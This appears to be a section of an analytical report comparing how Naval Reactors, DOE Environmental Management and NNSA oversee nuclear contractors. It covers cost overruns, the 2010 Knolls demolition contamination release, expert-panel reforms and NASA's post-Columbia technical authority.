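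It is still only one project, and it doesn't show how well Naval Reactors controls the cost of designing and buying reactors. Naval Reactors' next large building, for examining used fuel, is at too early a stage to provide more evidence. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts that building's cost at $3.23 billion, 7 per cent more than two years earlier, and its completion a year later than previously estimated. The approved cost range is $1.63 billion to $5 billion, so the cost could grow by half and remain within it.

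### Why the naval project overran

In December 2024, GAO's *Naval Reactors* examined what went wrong with the spent fuel project. Fluor blamed the first cost increase, in 2019, on a shortage of builders. Fluor and Naval Reactors blamed the second, in 2021, on the pandemic and unexpected ground conditions. These two increases totaled about $640 million.

The next two added $2.2 billion, and bad concrete contributed to both. The subcontractor building the foundation hadn't fully understood the quality requirements, and the foundation cracked. Work stopped for about four months from February 2022. Fluor took some of the work away from the subcontractor and had to find another company to do it. Fluor also had trouble placing the last major construction contract.

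Part of the overrun therefore came from holding the work to a nuclear standard. The project's own quality checks found the defects, and the contractors repaired them. Leaving the cracks alone might have saved money, but it would have been careless. A careful owner would have made sure that the subcontractor understood the requirements before it poured the concrete.

Naval Reactors was several steps away from the workers pouring the concrete. It oversaw Fluor, which hired the engineering company Jacobs to manage construction, and Jacobs supervised the builders. In April 2020 Fluor reported that the construction subcontractor was slow to correct quality problems. It reported much the same in September 2023, when many corrections were a year overdue and some were two years overdue.

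Naval Reactors told GAO that it oversaw its contractors intrusively, but it relied on Fluor to do the routine quality audits and explain each cost increase. Project managers signed Fluor's explanations, and the auditors belonged to a division that ultimately answered to project management. The department's project order requires an independent analysis of the causes whenever a project exceeds its baseline, but Naval Reactors' version of the rules didn't include this requirement. On this project, Naval Reactors depended on its contractor's self-assessment much as Environmental Management does at the cleanup sites.

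The estimates had similar weaknesses. A Pentagon office assessed the cost independently in 2018, but nobody outside the project's chain of command did so for the later revisions GAO examined. For the third revision, in 2022, Naval Reactors didn't calculate the probability of finishing on time, because it had set the completion date according to the fleet's needs. Naval Reactors also assumed little risk of further cost growth, relying on expert judgement rather than the costs of past projects. The budget has since risen by another 51 per cent. Naval Reactors approved the latest figure in May 2025 and estimates an 80 per cent chance of finishing within it. The project's largest construction contract dates from the same month, so much of the difficult work was still to come.

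GAO recommended independent reviews of the project's costs, schedule and quality. NNSA agreed but said it had already completed two of them, the analysis of the overruns and the assessment of quality. GAO disagreed because the people who had done or signed that work were project managers or reported to them.

Because of the delay, unprocessed fuel from aircraft carriers is accumulating in Idaho, and Naval Reactors expects to need until the early 2040s to clear the backlog. The facility is also taking a growing share of the programme's money. It received $199 million in fiscal 2025. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) requested $526 million for fiscal 2026, and the 2027 request is $692 million, or 29 per cent of Naval Reactors' total request within the department's budget.

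The cost and schedule records are consistent with the safety evidence. Naval Reactors has supervised reactor crews for decades, but it seldom builds large nuclear facilities. Its engineers' expertise in reactors may have been of limited use in resolving problems with a concrete subcontractor.

### Hanford's waste treatment plant

Environmental Management had a larger failure at Hanford's waste treatment plant. In December 2000 the department hired Bechtel to design and build the plant for $4.3 billion, with completion in 2011. By 2006 the estimate had risen to $12.3 billion and the completion date had moved to 2019. Builders had started work long before engineers finished the design. In 2012 the department halted much of the work on two of the main buildings because of unsolved technical problems, including problems with waste mixing, which Walter Tamosaitis had questioned.

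A 2016 revision raised the budget to $16.8 billion, nearly four times the contract price of $4.3 billion, although the new budget covered finishing only the part of the plant that treats the less radioactive waste. That part began making glass in October 2025. The cost growth isn't directly comparable with the naval facility's 169 per cent, because the contract price was set when engineers had barely begun to design the plant.

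Even this plant accounts for only a small part of Hanford's cleanup cost. The American Nuclear Society's *Cost to finish cleaning up Hanford site could exceed $589 billion* (2025) reports that the department's 2025 estimates for finishing the cleanup ranged from $364 billion to more than $589 billion. The lower figure had risen by more than 21 per cent since 2022. The department assumes that active cleanup will last until 2086, so its estimates are bound to be rough.

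### Cheaper demolition at the naval sites

Cleaning up the naval sites will cost an estimated $6.5 billion, which federal accounts record as an environmental liability. This includes about $2 billion for Idaho, $1.8 billion for Kesselring, $1.4 billion for Knolls and $1.3 billion for Bettis. The estimate covers old dumps, disused prototypes and buildings still in use, but not newer concerns such as PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) in the soil. It is about 1 per cent of what Environmental Management expects to spend on its own sites.

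In May 2019 the two offices agreed that Environmental Management would demolish most of the disused buildings. Naval Reactors pays for the work and remains responsible for the contamination. The plan covers three large projects in Idaho and 16 at the other three sites. GAO reports that Naval Reactors had estimated this work would cost $5.8 billion in 2025 dollars, while Environmental Management's estimates total about $1 billion.

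The $5.8 billion estimate is separate from the $6.5 billion. Naval Reactors made it in 2018, before the partnership, and later adjusted it for inflation. Naval Reactors describes its liability estimates as conservative, meaning they are the most it expects the work to cost. Its officials told GAO that the 2018 figure was a general reference point and didn't directly show what Naval Reactors would have spent. The apparent saving of $4.8 billion therefore comes from comparing an upper limit with an expected cost, and the real saving is probably smaller.

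The cost difference is probably real, because Environmental Management has finished one of the projects. It demolished S1W, an early submarine prototype in Idaho, for about $117 million. Naval Reactors' adjusted estimate was $870 million. Even a third of that estimate, $290 million, is more than twice what Environmental Management spent.

Naval Reactors officials attribute most of the saving to Environmental Management's contractors. Environmental Management already had a demolition workforce in Idaho and could add the naval buildings to an existing contract. For the other sites, it has a pool of nine large and 14 small companies that compete for work. It can put several demolition projects into one contract and hold some back until it sees how the company performs on the first.

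Environmental Management also applied less rigid radiation controls, adjusting its precautions to the task and the contamination present. When Naval Reactors demolished buildings itself, it could require workers to remove particular sources of radioactivity first. That made sense in buildings that would stay in use, but it was slow and expensive in buildings about to be demolished. The strictness that helped keep doses low at the naval laboratories was therefore partly responsible for the high cost of demolition. Naval Reactors adopted a more flexible approach in July 2019.

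In Idaho, the contractor saved money by repairing a broken 125-ton crane instead of renting one. It also found a way to cut up another prototype inside its building, so Naval Reactors can then use the building as a warehouse. Officials said a similar new warehouse would have cost more than the entire demolition project.

GAO compared the costs and schedules of the two approaches, but not their radiation doses or accidents, so its study doesn't show whether cheaper work exposed anyone to more radiation. This is a significant gap, given the series of radiological events under Environmental Management's Idaho cleanup contractor, although GAO didn't connect those events with the naval demolition.

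Environmental Management's estimates may also prove too low. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) found that changes made after Environmental Management awarded work to contractors increased costs by more than $500 million at the sites examined. The costs of two pieces of work in Idaho grew by only 6 and 12 per cent, but the cost of one in Nevada grew by 150 per cent. Even if the naval work cost twice as much as Environmental Management expects, the total would be about a third of Naval Reactors' estimate.

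The schedule is more doubtful than the saving. The two offices first planned to finish by 2050, then moved the date to 2035 so that contractors wouldn't have to disband and reassemble their workforce. Six of the 16 projects outside Idaho are due to finish in 2035 itself. Under its plans, Naval Reactors would be short by $64 million to $82 million a year from 2031, and its sites may not prepare all the buildings in time. Its 2027 budget request would cut cleanup funding by a third, to $86 million, before a large increase planned for 2029.

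If money runs out, Naval Reactors will probably leave a huge steel sphere at Kesselring until later, because it poses little risk. The agency has given priority to a laboratory at Bettis where contaminated soil could threaten nearby water. These plans call for some caution, because before the partnership Naval Reactors often moved demolition money to other building work. At the old rate of spending, it would have needed more than 100 years to finish.

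The kind of work can greatly affect an overseer's results. Environmental Management did well with demolition, where several experienced companies could compete to knock down similar buildings, but badly with the treatment plant, where one company had to build a kind of plant that nobody had built before. An overseer's general reputation was a poor guide to either result.

### Fewer reviews of large projects

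In March 2025 Secretary of Energy Chris Wright ordered changes that would reduce outside scrutiny of construction at the department's laboratories. Senior officials could delegate approval of projects costing up to $300 million, compared with $50 million before. Officials interpreted the order as also exempting these projects from many independent reviews. Projects between $300 million and $1 billion would have reviews only at certain decision points and would no longer require annual checks by outside experts during construction. Rules for the largest projects would stay the same.

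The change could affect up to 66 of the 80 projects under way at the laboratories and weapons sites in January 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned GAO in a 2025 letter that less oversight could lead to larger overruns and longer delays.

Although the formal revision stalled, the Office of Science let laboratory directors, who work for the contractors, approve the stages of 20 projects. NNSA refused to do the same because its lawyers advised that only federal employees could make such decisions. But in September 2025 it obtained permission to combine some approvals and drop reviews that the law doesn't require.

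GAO assessed the changes in July 2026 and said it was too early to know their effect. Supporters argue that federal officials were reviewing documents that laboratory directors had already approved, and that experts' time is better spent on projects in trouble. GAO replied that with fewer reviews, officials could discover problems later than they otherwise would and have less reason to trust the estimates.

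The existing overruns don't settle this dispute. Among NNSA's 16 projects, the eight with baselines below $300 million account for only about 8 per cent of the total overrun, so the order would leave scrutiny of most of the money at risk much the same. The costs of those eight projects have still grown by 27 per cent under the old rules, which suggests that reviews alone didn't keep them on budget. The naval spent fuel facility is a reason for caution about the order, because its managers analysed their own overruns and the overruns continued.

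It may be impossible to tell whether the new approach works. GAO found that neither the department nor NNSA had set specific goals or measures for it, and that officials planned to rely on the annual ratings of each contractor. The remaining reviews may also suffer because the department's Office of Project Management, which could carry out some of them, lost about 60 per cent of its staff in 2025, according to GAO.

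## The same companies and the same ground under different overseers

Naval Reactors might have a better safety record simply because it hired better companies. General Electric, Westinghouse, Bechtel and Fluor have all worked in both systems, so they help test this explanation. The Knolls site offers another test, because Naval Reactors looked after a plutonium research plant there for decades before Environmental Management took it over and demolished it.

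### Four companies in both systems

| Company | Site and period | Overseer | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | Knolls, 1940s to early 1990s | Naval Reactors, for the reactor work | Good audit in 1991, but an asbestos overexposure in 1986 |
| General Electric | Hanford, 1946 to mid-1960s | Atomic Energy Commission | Many of the tanks that leaked date from this period |
| Westinghouse | Bettis, late 1940s to late 1990s | Naval Reactors | Good audit in 1991 |
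| Westinghouse | Hanford, 1987 to 1996 | Department of Energy | Field office approved its own corrections without an independent check |
| Westinghouse | Savannah River, from 1989 | Department of Energy | Reactor restart fell behind schedule |
| Bechtel | Bettis from the late 1990s and Knolls from 2009, both until 2018 | Naval Reactors | Mostly favourable audit in 2016, with some gaps in safety documents |
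| Bechtel, with partners | Los Alamos, 2006 to 2018 | NNSA | Plutonium work suspended in 2013, waste drum burst in 2014 |
| Bechtel | Hanford's waste treatment plant, from 2000 | Environmental Management | Safety Board found in 2011 that managers discouraged safety concerns |
| Fluor | Both naval laboratories, from 2018 | Naval Reactors | Low injury rate by the programme's own figures, large overrun on the spent fuel building |
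| Fluor, with partners | Savannah River, from 2008 | Department of Energy | Safety Board warned in 2019 about possible accident doses at the tritium facilities |

The General Electric comparison is the weakest. The company left Hanford in the 1960s, and GAO's evidence on radiation doses at the naval laboratories begins in 1967, so the two records barely overlap. General Electric also buried chemicals at Knolls until 1978, so it left contaminated ground while working for each overseer.

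Westinghouse is a more useful comparison, because in 1990 it was running Bettis, Hanford and Savannah River. But it had been at Bettis for about four decades and had only recently arrived at the other two. Other companies had filled most of Hanford's leaking tanks and run Savannah River's reactors for more than 30 years. Westinghouse was partly responsible for the slow restart of those reactors, however, so its long experience at Bettis didn't guarantee good results elsewhere.

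The two naval laboratories also show how different companies performed under the same overseer. After the 1986 asbestos overexposure, which happened under General Electric, Naval Reactors' Pittsburgh office considered ordering a review of Westinghouse's asbestos work. According to GAO, it decided against this because reviews at Bettis and Idaho that year had already covered the same issues. Naval Reactors' oversight had not made the two companies equally careful. By 1990, however, General Electric's Knolls laboratory had stricter asbestos rules than Westinghouse's Bettis, so Naval Reactors had helped the weaker contractor improve.

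Bechtel provides the best comparison. When the DOE Office of Inspector General audited the naval programme in 2016, a Bechtel subsidiary ran all four of the programme's sites. Bechtel was also a partner in the company that ran Los Alamos, and it was building Hanford's waste treatment plant. Bechtel therefore helped manage the sites covered by both the inspector general's critical audit of Los Alamos in 2015 and its much milder naval audit a year later.

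Even so, the managers and staff were different. Bechtel ran the naval laboratories alone, but at Los Alamos it shared control with the University of California and other companies, so a poor result there might have been its partners' fault. At Hanford its job was to design and build a new kind of waste plant, and a company that operates reactors well may not be good at that.

Bechtel also had trouble at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, where its joint venture Bechtel Jacobs did cleanup work. In May 2004 one of the venture's subcontractors released radioactive material while transporting it. The Department of Energy's *Type B Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004) examined the accident. The department's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty* (2005) proposed a $247,500 penalty for it and a second contamination event in August 2004. Bechtel was also running Bettis at the time,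 but the department couldn't have fined it there under a nuclear safety rule that doesn't bind Naval Reactors, so comparing the company's fines in the two systems would be unfair.

Fluor's record is less favorable to Naval Reactors. Hiring this large, experienced construction company did not prevent the overrun on Naval Reactors' spent fuel building.

### New companies under the same overseer

Knolls and Bettis also changed contractors while Naval Reactors remained their overseer. Knolls passed from General Electric to Lockheed Martin and then to Bechtel, while Bettis passed from Westinghouse to Bechtel. Fluor took over both in 2018. Outside auditors reached broadly favourable conclusions in 1991, under the original companies, and again in 2016, under Bechtel. The figures from Fluor's time are also good, but they come from the programme itself.

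Criticality safety problems at Los Alamos's plutonium facility persisted through two changes of contractor. Federal assessors noticed the problems under the University of California. The problems halted work under Bechtel and its partners and continued under Triad. The university has had a part in all three contractors, so neither change was complete.

Most employees stay when the contractor changes, which may help explain why a new company often makes little difference. It also limits what the table can show, because two sites run by Bechtel may have had very few people in common.

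In these histories, Naval Reactors and the weapons programme often hired the same companies, so Naval Reactors did not succeed simply because it hired better ones. The naval laboratories may still have had better staff, either because companies sent their best managers there or because good reactor engineers preferred to work there. But the director of Naval Reactors has a legal say in choosing and training the people who operate the reactors, so better staff could be partly a result of the oversight.

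### The plutonium plant at Knolls

The Atomic Energy Commission built the Separations Process Research Unit at Knolls between 1947 and 1949 to find better ways of separating plutonium and uranium from irradiated fuel. The fuel came from Hanford, and the methods developed at Knolls were later used at Hanford and Savannah River, as Rampe describes in *Accelerated Remediation and Nuclear Facility Demolition at the Separations Process Research Unit*.

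The plant worked only on a laboratory scale, from February 1950 to October 1953, but it produced a lot of waste. Workers evaporated about 9 million gallons of radioactive liquid and packed the remaining 22,000 gallons or so into drums, according to the Department of Energy. Some of the drums leaked. By 1991 Knolls had removed 1,074 cubic yards of contaminated soil from one storage area and several truckloads from another. Environmental Management's contractor later dug up about 12,000 cubic yards from one part of the site and planned to remove another 6,000 from elsewhere.

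GAO attributed this contamination to work done before Naval Reactors became involved with the site, which is only partly right. Duggan (2020), in *Demolition Completion Report for SPRU Facility*, writes that Knolls stored its own liquid waste in the plant's underground tanks until 1978 and put other liquids in them after that. Rampe, who managed the cleanup for the department, also says that Naval Reactors' contractors used the tanks. By the time of the cleanup, the tanks held waste from both programmes.

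Knolls had tried to empty the tanks twice. The first attempt, in 1964 and 1965, removed an estimated 2,377 curies of radioactivity. The second, in 1978, removed only about two more curies, by Rampe's figures. Knolls concluded that removing the rest would take a "heroic effort". An estimated 146 curies remained when the department began its cleanup.

Naval Reactors otherwise looked after the old plant fairly carefully. GAO found that Knolls routinely monitored the buildings and used special procedures for maintenance. Knolls also collected groundwater near one building and treated it before release, even though the radioactivity was already below federal and state limits. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency concluded that Knolls posed no imminent danger to human health or the environment.

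But the plant also had failures. In 1983 a waste tank overflowed in a tunnel connected to it. In the late 1980s or early 1990s, water leaked into other tunnels and a pump failed, leaving one tunnel and its sumps highly contaminated. GAO's 1991 description of the old plant mentions neither event.

Cleanup was also slow under Naval Reactors. In 1991 GAO expected the buildings and tanks to be gone by the late 1990s, but Environmental Management didn't start work at the site until February 2000. Its contractor had to take apart contaminated buildings, which is much harder than keeping them closed, and when it entered them in 2009, it found areas that nobody had visited since the 1960s.

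### The release in 2010

A Department of Energy field office, not Naval Reactors, was overseeing the demolition when it went wrong. Naval Reactors' own field office had transferred the main research building to that office in November 2008 and the waste-processing building, known as H2, in April 2009. The Department of Energy office worked for Environmental Management and existed only for this project.

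The department had hired Washington Group International, which URS owned, to demolish the buildings. URS also employed Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford's waste treatment plant. In July 2009 the department used money from that year's economic stimulus law to speed up the demolition, and moved the completion date up from December to September 2011.

The plan was to spray contaminated surfaces with a coating that would hold radioactive dust in place, then demolish the buildings in the open air. Open-air demolition of H2 began on 23 September 2010. Six days later, workers were tearing out and crushing parts of an evaporator that had concentrated radioactive waste. When the crew stopped for lunch, a radiation monitor sounded an alarm, and a technician found contamination on the boots of all four equipment operators.

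The Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2011) describes what the accident investigators found. The company hadn't applied the coating to the columns that workers were removing. A survey less than two weeks earlier had found heavy contamination on the floor of the same area, but the work permit didn't require a radiation technician to be present when workers took out the columns. Nobody had done the periodic surveys that the permit did require. Several workers described pressure to keep up production and said people were afraid to raise concerns.

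By that evening, technicians, helped by surveyors from the naval laboratory, had found contamination on the ground and on roofs near the demolition area. But according to the Department of Energy's *Type B Accident Investigation of the September 29, 2010, Radiological Contamination Event* (2010), the project's own managers took several days to understand how serious the release was. Contamination in the debris was at least 100 times the allowable limit.

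Knolls tested more than 100 of its workers and found no detectable radioactive material in their bodies, so the health consequences seem to have been small.

A tropical storm dropped more than seven inches of rain on the site over the next two days. Duggan, who worked for the demolition contractor, writes that water with about 100 times the radioactivity that the project's treatment system could discharge ran from the H2 basement onto a hillside. He adds that surveys found no raised readings beyond an area already marked as contaminated. However, Nartker (2014) reports in *SPRU Schedule Slips Once Again* that the incidents that autumn also spread contamination to a local river.

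The Department of Energy (2011) proposed a $412,500 penalty against the company. The department was partly responsible too, because its own recent assessments of the project's radiation protection, like the contractor's, had missed the important weaknesses. A field office on the site isn't always enough. Environmental Management had one devoted to this single cleanup project and still didn't notice that the contractor was unprepared.

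The accident stopped most work for about two years. The department then changed the contract to require the company to build enclosures with filtered ventilation and remove much of the contamination inside them before demolishing anything in the open. Part of the new goal was to keep air outside the work area no more radioactive than normal.

These changes and bad weather helped raise the project's expected cost from the original contract's $66.9 million to $254.5 million, the department's estimate in September 2014. URS thought the total might exceed $300 million and disputed how much of it the company should pay. Demolition finished in 2018, and the department returned the land to Naval Reactors on 16 December 2020, according to *DOE Successfully Transfers SPRU Site, Achieving EM 2020 Priority* (Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, 2020). That was more than nine years later than planned.

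### Would Naval Reactors have done better?

The Knolls demolition somewhat weakens the case for Environmental Management's cheaper methods. Naval Reactors' slower practice of removing sources of radioactivity before demolition might have prevented this release, because the immediate cause was crushing contaminated equipment in the open air. After the accident, the department adopted a similar approach at much greater expense. But the cheap demolition of the S1W prototype in Idaho suggests that strict precautions aren't worth the cost in every building.

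The effect of the overseer is also hard to separate from that of the company. URS never ran the naval laboratories, and investigators found workers afraid to speak up on two of its projects, at Knolls and at Hanford's waste treatment plant. Environmental Management oversaw both projects, so the company, the overseer or both could be at fault.

The later spread of contamination during the demolition of Hanford's former plutonium plant suggests that URS wasn't the whole problem. Environmental Management oversaw that demolition too, but the Department of Energy (2019) cited a different contractor, CH2M Hill Plateau Remediation, for safety violations. However, both accidents involved old buildings contaminated with plutonium, which are unusually difficult to demolish. Naval Reactors handed over its own plutonium building before demolition began, so there is no record of how well it would have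 overseen the job.

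## Expert panels and attempts to copy the naval system

If the overseer matters more than the company, the weapons laboratories should improve under an overseer more like Naval Reactors. Congress tried this in 1999 by creating NNSA. NASA also borrowed from the naval system after losing the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Each copied only part of the system, so their experience gives some idea of which parts matter.

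### How Congress created NNSA

In early 1999, newspapers reported that China had obtained secret American warhead designs, and investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. The case against him largely collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a single charge of mishandling secret information. But the scandal made the Department of Energy's security a national issue. In June 1999, a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, called the department "a dysfunctional bureaucracy incapable of reforming itself".

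The Rudman report offered Congress two remedies, a completely independent agency for nuclear weapons or a "semi-autonomous" one inside the department. The semi-autonomous agency would be strictly separated from the rest of the department, and its director would report only to the Secretary. The report cited the National Reconnaissance Office, the part of the Defense Department that buys spy satellites, as a semi-autonomous agency that had worked fairly well.

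In October 1999, Congress chose to make NNSA a semi-autonomous agency within the department. Mac Thornberry, who led the House panel on the reorganisation, later described this as the more conservative option. At a hearing in March 2014, he recalled that NNSA's designers had studied Naval Reactors to see why it succeeded and what they could copy (House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel on the Governance of the Nuclear*, 2015). Thornberry thought that officials all over the department had second-guessed the weapons programme to justify their own jobs. The new law was meant to shield the programme from everyone except the Secretary.

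Naval Reactors became part of NNSA but kept its director's legal authority and a general exemption from the department's orders. The weapons side of NNSA received no such exemption.

Some members of Congress expected the plan to fail. In *DOE for the 21st Century* (2017), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record of a 2016 hearing, Representative Diana DeGette recalled her mentor John Dingell warning that a new agency wouldn't solve the laboratories' management problems and would probably make them worse.

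### The panel of 2014

In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through three security fences at Y-12. Frequent false alarms had made the guards complacent, and they responded slowly. About 100 federal employees oversaw the site, and inspectors had earlier cited it as an example of good security. The government dismissed the contractor. Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, was one of three people who investigated the break-in for the Secretary of Energy. As far as he could discover, the federal officials involved either moved to other jobs at the same level or faced no action.

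Congress then appointed a 12-member panel, led by Augustine and retired admiral Richard Mies, to examine how the government ran the weapons programme. The panel read thousands of pages of earlier studies, visited sites, heard dozens of expert witnesses, and compared NNSA with successful high-technology organisations in government and industry.

After five months of work, Augustine and Mies (2014) told Congress in *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel on the Governance* that "the 'NNSA experiment' involving creation of a semi-autonomous organization has failed". They were concerned that NNSA had lost the trust of the Defense Department, its main customer, because it could not deliver weapons and buildings on time and within budget. They didn't doubt that the country's nuclear weapons worked.

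The panel also described a breakdown of trust between federal officials and the laboratories. It wanted to restore a relationship in which the government decides what it needs and the laboratory decides how to provide it. The panel thought that over two decades this had become an adversarial relationship between customer and contractor. NNSA officials controlled the laboratories through rigid budgets, milestones and compliance checklists, and left laboratory leaders out of decisions about strategy.

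One federal field representative told the panel that five organisations gave him direction on safety and infrastructure, including the Safety Board, which has no power to direct anyone. According to the panel, the department lacked the analysts to evaluate the Board's advice, so it carried more weight than Congress intended. A more competent overseer could have accepted good recommendations and given convincing reasons for rejecting others.

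### Naval Reactors as a benchmark

The panel credited Naval Reactors with "world class performance" and used it as one of its models. Its list of what successful organisations have in common fits Naval Reactors closely:

- Leaders serve for a long time and have extensive experience of the work.
- The organisation recruits excellent people early and trains them in its culture.
- Field offices are small but have the expertise and authority to oversee contractors.
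- Bad news reaches senior managers quickly.
- Managers treat safety as part of the job, especially when the work is hazardous.
- Contracts pay a very low fixed fee, or a fee tied to the main mission.

The list also drew on other organisations, such as the Navy office responsible for submarine-launched missiles, and Augustine and Mies did not say which features came from which organisation. More importantly, the panel could not establish what made these organisations succeed just by listing what they shared. It would also have needed to check whether unsuccessful organisations lacked these features.

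The naval example also conflicts with some of the panel's advice. The panel blamed detailed checking for much of the distrust at the weapons laboratories, but Naval Reactors' field offices carried out hundreds of audits a year around 1990 and did not let the naval laboratories decide on their own how to do the work.

A difference in who does the checking may reconcile the two. Augustine complained that NNSA had separated responsibility for producing weapons from responsibility for safety, security and the environment. Support staff could therefore stop work without answering for the delay. In the naval system, the same director is responsible for building reactors and for their safety, so one person deals with both an inspector's demand and its effect on the schedule.

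NNSA also lost some of its operating experience when its headquarters took over the work of the Albuquerque Operations Office in 2002. The office had coordinated the design, testing and production of weapons throughout the Cold War, and the panel thought that decades of expertise disappeared in the transfer. In this respect the reformed system moved further from the naval one. But the Albuquerque office had also overseen Los Alamos and other sites when the weapons complex almost shut down, so experience alone had not guaranteed good oversight.

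GAO disagreed with part of the panel's diagnosis. It had concluded that NNSA's problems came from ineffective rather than excessive oversight, and that making the agency more independent was unnecessary. Representative Jim Cooper asked Augustine and Mies in writing whether they agreed with GAO. They replied with a list of bad cost estimates and did not address the question about independence.

### Less oversight at Kansas City

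The panel's favourite example of reform within NNSA, the Kansas City Plant, was very different from Naval Reactors. The plant makes parts for weapons but does little nuclear work. From 2005 the department exempted the plant from many departmental orders and let it follow ordinary industrial standards, with outside experts checking compliance.

Plant officials estimated that this removed about 55 per cent of the department's special requirements. An independent audit in 2008 estimated the personnel savings at about 12 per cent, and the federal office at the site shrank from 50 people to 40. In 2012 the plant reported 0.4 injury cases per 100 full-time workers, compared with 0.9 for the whole weapons complex and 2.4 for American industry.

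These results suggest that some of the department's rules added cost without making the plant safer. They provide much less evidence about plutonium work, because a factory making electrical parts can adopt a proven industrial standard, but Los Alamos cannot do so for most of its work. NNSA's review team wanted to try the approach only for non-nuclear work at Sandia and the Nevada site, but headquarters refused.

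Kansas City and Naval Reactors were both exempt from the department's general orders and had clear standards to use instead. They differed greatly in how closely federal officials watched the contractor. The right amount of inspection may therefore depend on how hazardous the work is, while clear standards help almost everywhere.

### The dispute over award fees

The 2014 panel also objected to the award fees at the weapons laboratories. It found that 80 per cent of the fee at one laboratory depended on matters other than the main mission. Augustine stressed that these matters were important too, but he and Mies thought such fees encouraged officials to check compliance instead of asking whether the laboratory was doing its job.

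In January 2022, NNSA's administrator set up an internal review called the Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative. The six federal employees who conducted it went further in their report that September, arguing for dropping award fees altogether and doubting that the contractors' parent companies were much help to the sites.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns against the weapons programme, made the opposite complaint, that contractors faced too few precise targets. The plan for rating the Los Alamos contractor shrank from 89 pages in fiscal 2012 to nine in fiscal 2013, and the group wanted concrete performance targets put back in the contracts.

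The record gives little support to either long or short rating plans. Before the break-in at Y-12, the contractor rated its own security management "excellent", and NNSA approved the rating and paid the fee. Los Alamos wrote its faulty waste procedure in 2012 and in December 2013 packed the drum that later burst, so that accident developed under both kinds of plan. At Rocky Flats, federal officials paid generous award fees while the plant broke environmental law.

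These cases suggest that an award fee depends on how well the official who sets it knows the site, because an official can't deduct money for an unknown problem. A fixed fee avoids paying contractors for undeserved good ratings, but it also removes a penalty for bad work. A fixed fee did not prevent the large overrun on Naval Reactors' spent fuel building.

A better test would compare weapons sites that have different kinds of fees. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) notes that NNSA's main site contracts include both award fees and fixed fees. But the sites do such different work that they would be hard to compare. The case against award fees still rests mainly on the judgement of people who have worked with them.

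### What happened to the reforms

Mies (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel on the Governance*, counted 19 major recommendations from the panel. One was to end NNSA's separate status and replace the agency with an Office of Nuclear Security fully inside the department, under a Secretary who knew the subject. The panel had praised the most autonomous part of NNSA but recommended less separation for the rest. It reasoned that culture and leadership mattered more than organisation, and that a partly separate agency had created duplicate offices and confused authority.

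Congress kept NNSA and asked the National Academies to follow its progress. In 2019 the Academies reported that a new administrator, who took office in February 2018, seemed to have put the agency on a promising path. By 2020 they judged that NNSA's governance had improved since 2014 but that the progress was fragile.

NNSA's legal position had hardly changed in those years, so it could evidently improve without more autonomy. But its budget had grown and a new national nuclear policy had given it clearer goals, and either change could have improved relations with the laboratories. NNSA's construction work also didn't improve, and overruns on its major projects more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

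The 14-member panel made 16 proposals in 2020. Leone reported in the trade newsletter *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor* that these included a fixed term for NNSA's administrator, an end to Senate confirmation for other senior managers, and closer contractual relationships with the laboratories. Jonathan Breul, who co-chaired the study, said the members had a "vigorous debate" about these ideas.

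A fixed term would have brought NNSA closer to the naval model. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the administrator the panel had praised, resigned in November 2020 after clashing with the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary cannot unilaterally end the naval director's term early.

NNSA turned the 2022 review's 18 recommendations into 15 reforms, and by early 2025 it considered 11 implemented. GAO examined six reforms in areas at high risk of waste or mismanagement and found that most of the plans lacked adequate goals, data and monitoring. By September 2024, NNSA had also disbanded the group that tracked all the reforms. It could therefore show that it had carried out most of the reforms, but not that they had worked. GAO made eight recommendations, and NNSA accepted them all.

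### NASA's independent technical authority

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch, and managers had not pursued engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. That August the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, published a report that compared NASA with Naval Reactors and with the Navy's separate programme for keeping submarines watertight.

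The board admired how the naval programmes kept technical requirements in place under pressure, encouraged disagreement, and learned from other organisations' accidents. Naval Reactors, for example, had a regular training course on the 1986 loss of NASA's shuttle Challenger, which it had taught to more than 5,000 of its people.

The board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and approve any exception to them. The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, so neither could influence its decisions.

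This copied Naval Reactors' relationship with the fleet more than its relationship with its laboratories. Ship captains can't relax the rules for their reactors, because an organisation outside their command controls those rules. Inside the naval programme, however, one director is responsible for technical decisions, cost and schedule.

NASA set up the authority in 2004 and 2005 under its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists called technical warrant holders. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon replaced this with a system that worked mainly through the directors of NASA's field centres.

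An early test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off. Michael Griffin, the NASA administrator, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight was safe. Everyone knew about the objection and discussed it, an improvement on 2003, when Columbia was lost. But the two officials could not stop the launch, whereas at Naval Reactors every relevant technical manager had to agree to a critical decision.

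The shuttle's later safety record can't show whether the reform worked. NASA lost two crews in the first 113 shuttle missions and none in the 22 that followed. Even if the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three.

### How much weight the panels deserve

Several people on these panels had reason to think well of the nuclear navy. Mies was a career submarine officer. Another member of the 2014 panel, Admiral Kirkland Donald, directed Naval Reactors from 2004 to 2012, so the panel's praise covered his own work. These panelists knew the programme better than most outsiders, but GAO's 1991 audit is stronger evidence because the auditors had no such connection.

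The 2014 panel also had close links with the weapons contractors. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, Mies and two other members sat on the boards of the companies that ran Los Alamos and Livermore, and a fourth member was a director of the company that ran Sandia. A fifth, Heather Wilson, had received $10,000 a month as a consultant to Sandia and a similar amount from Los Alamos. Augustine's former company owned the Sandia contractor.

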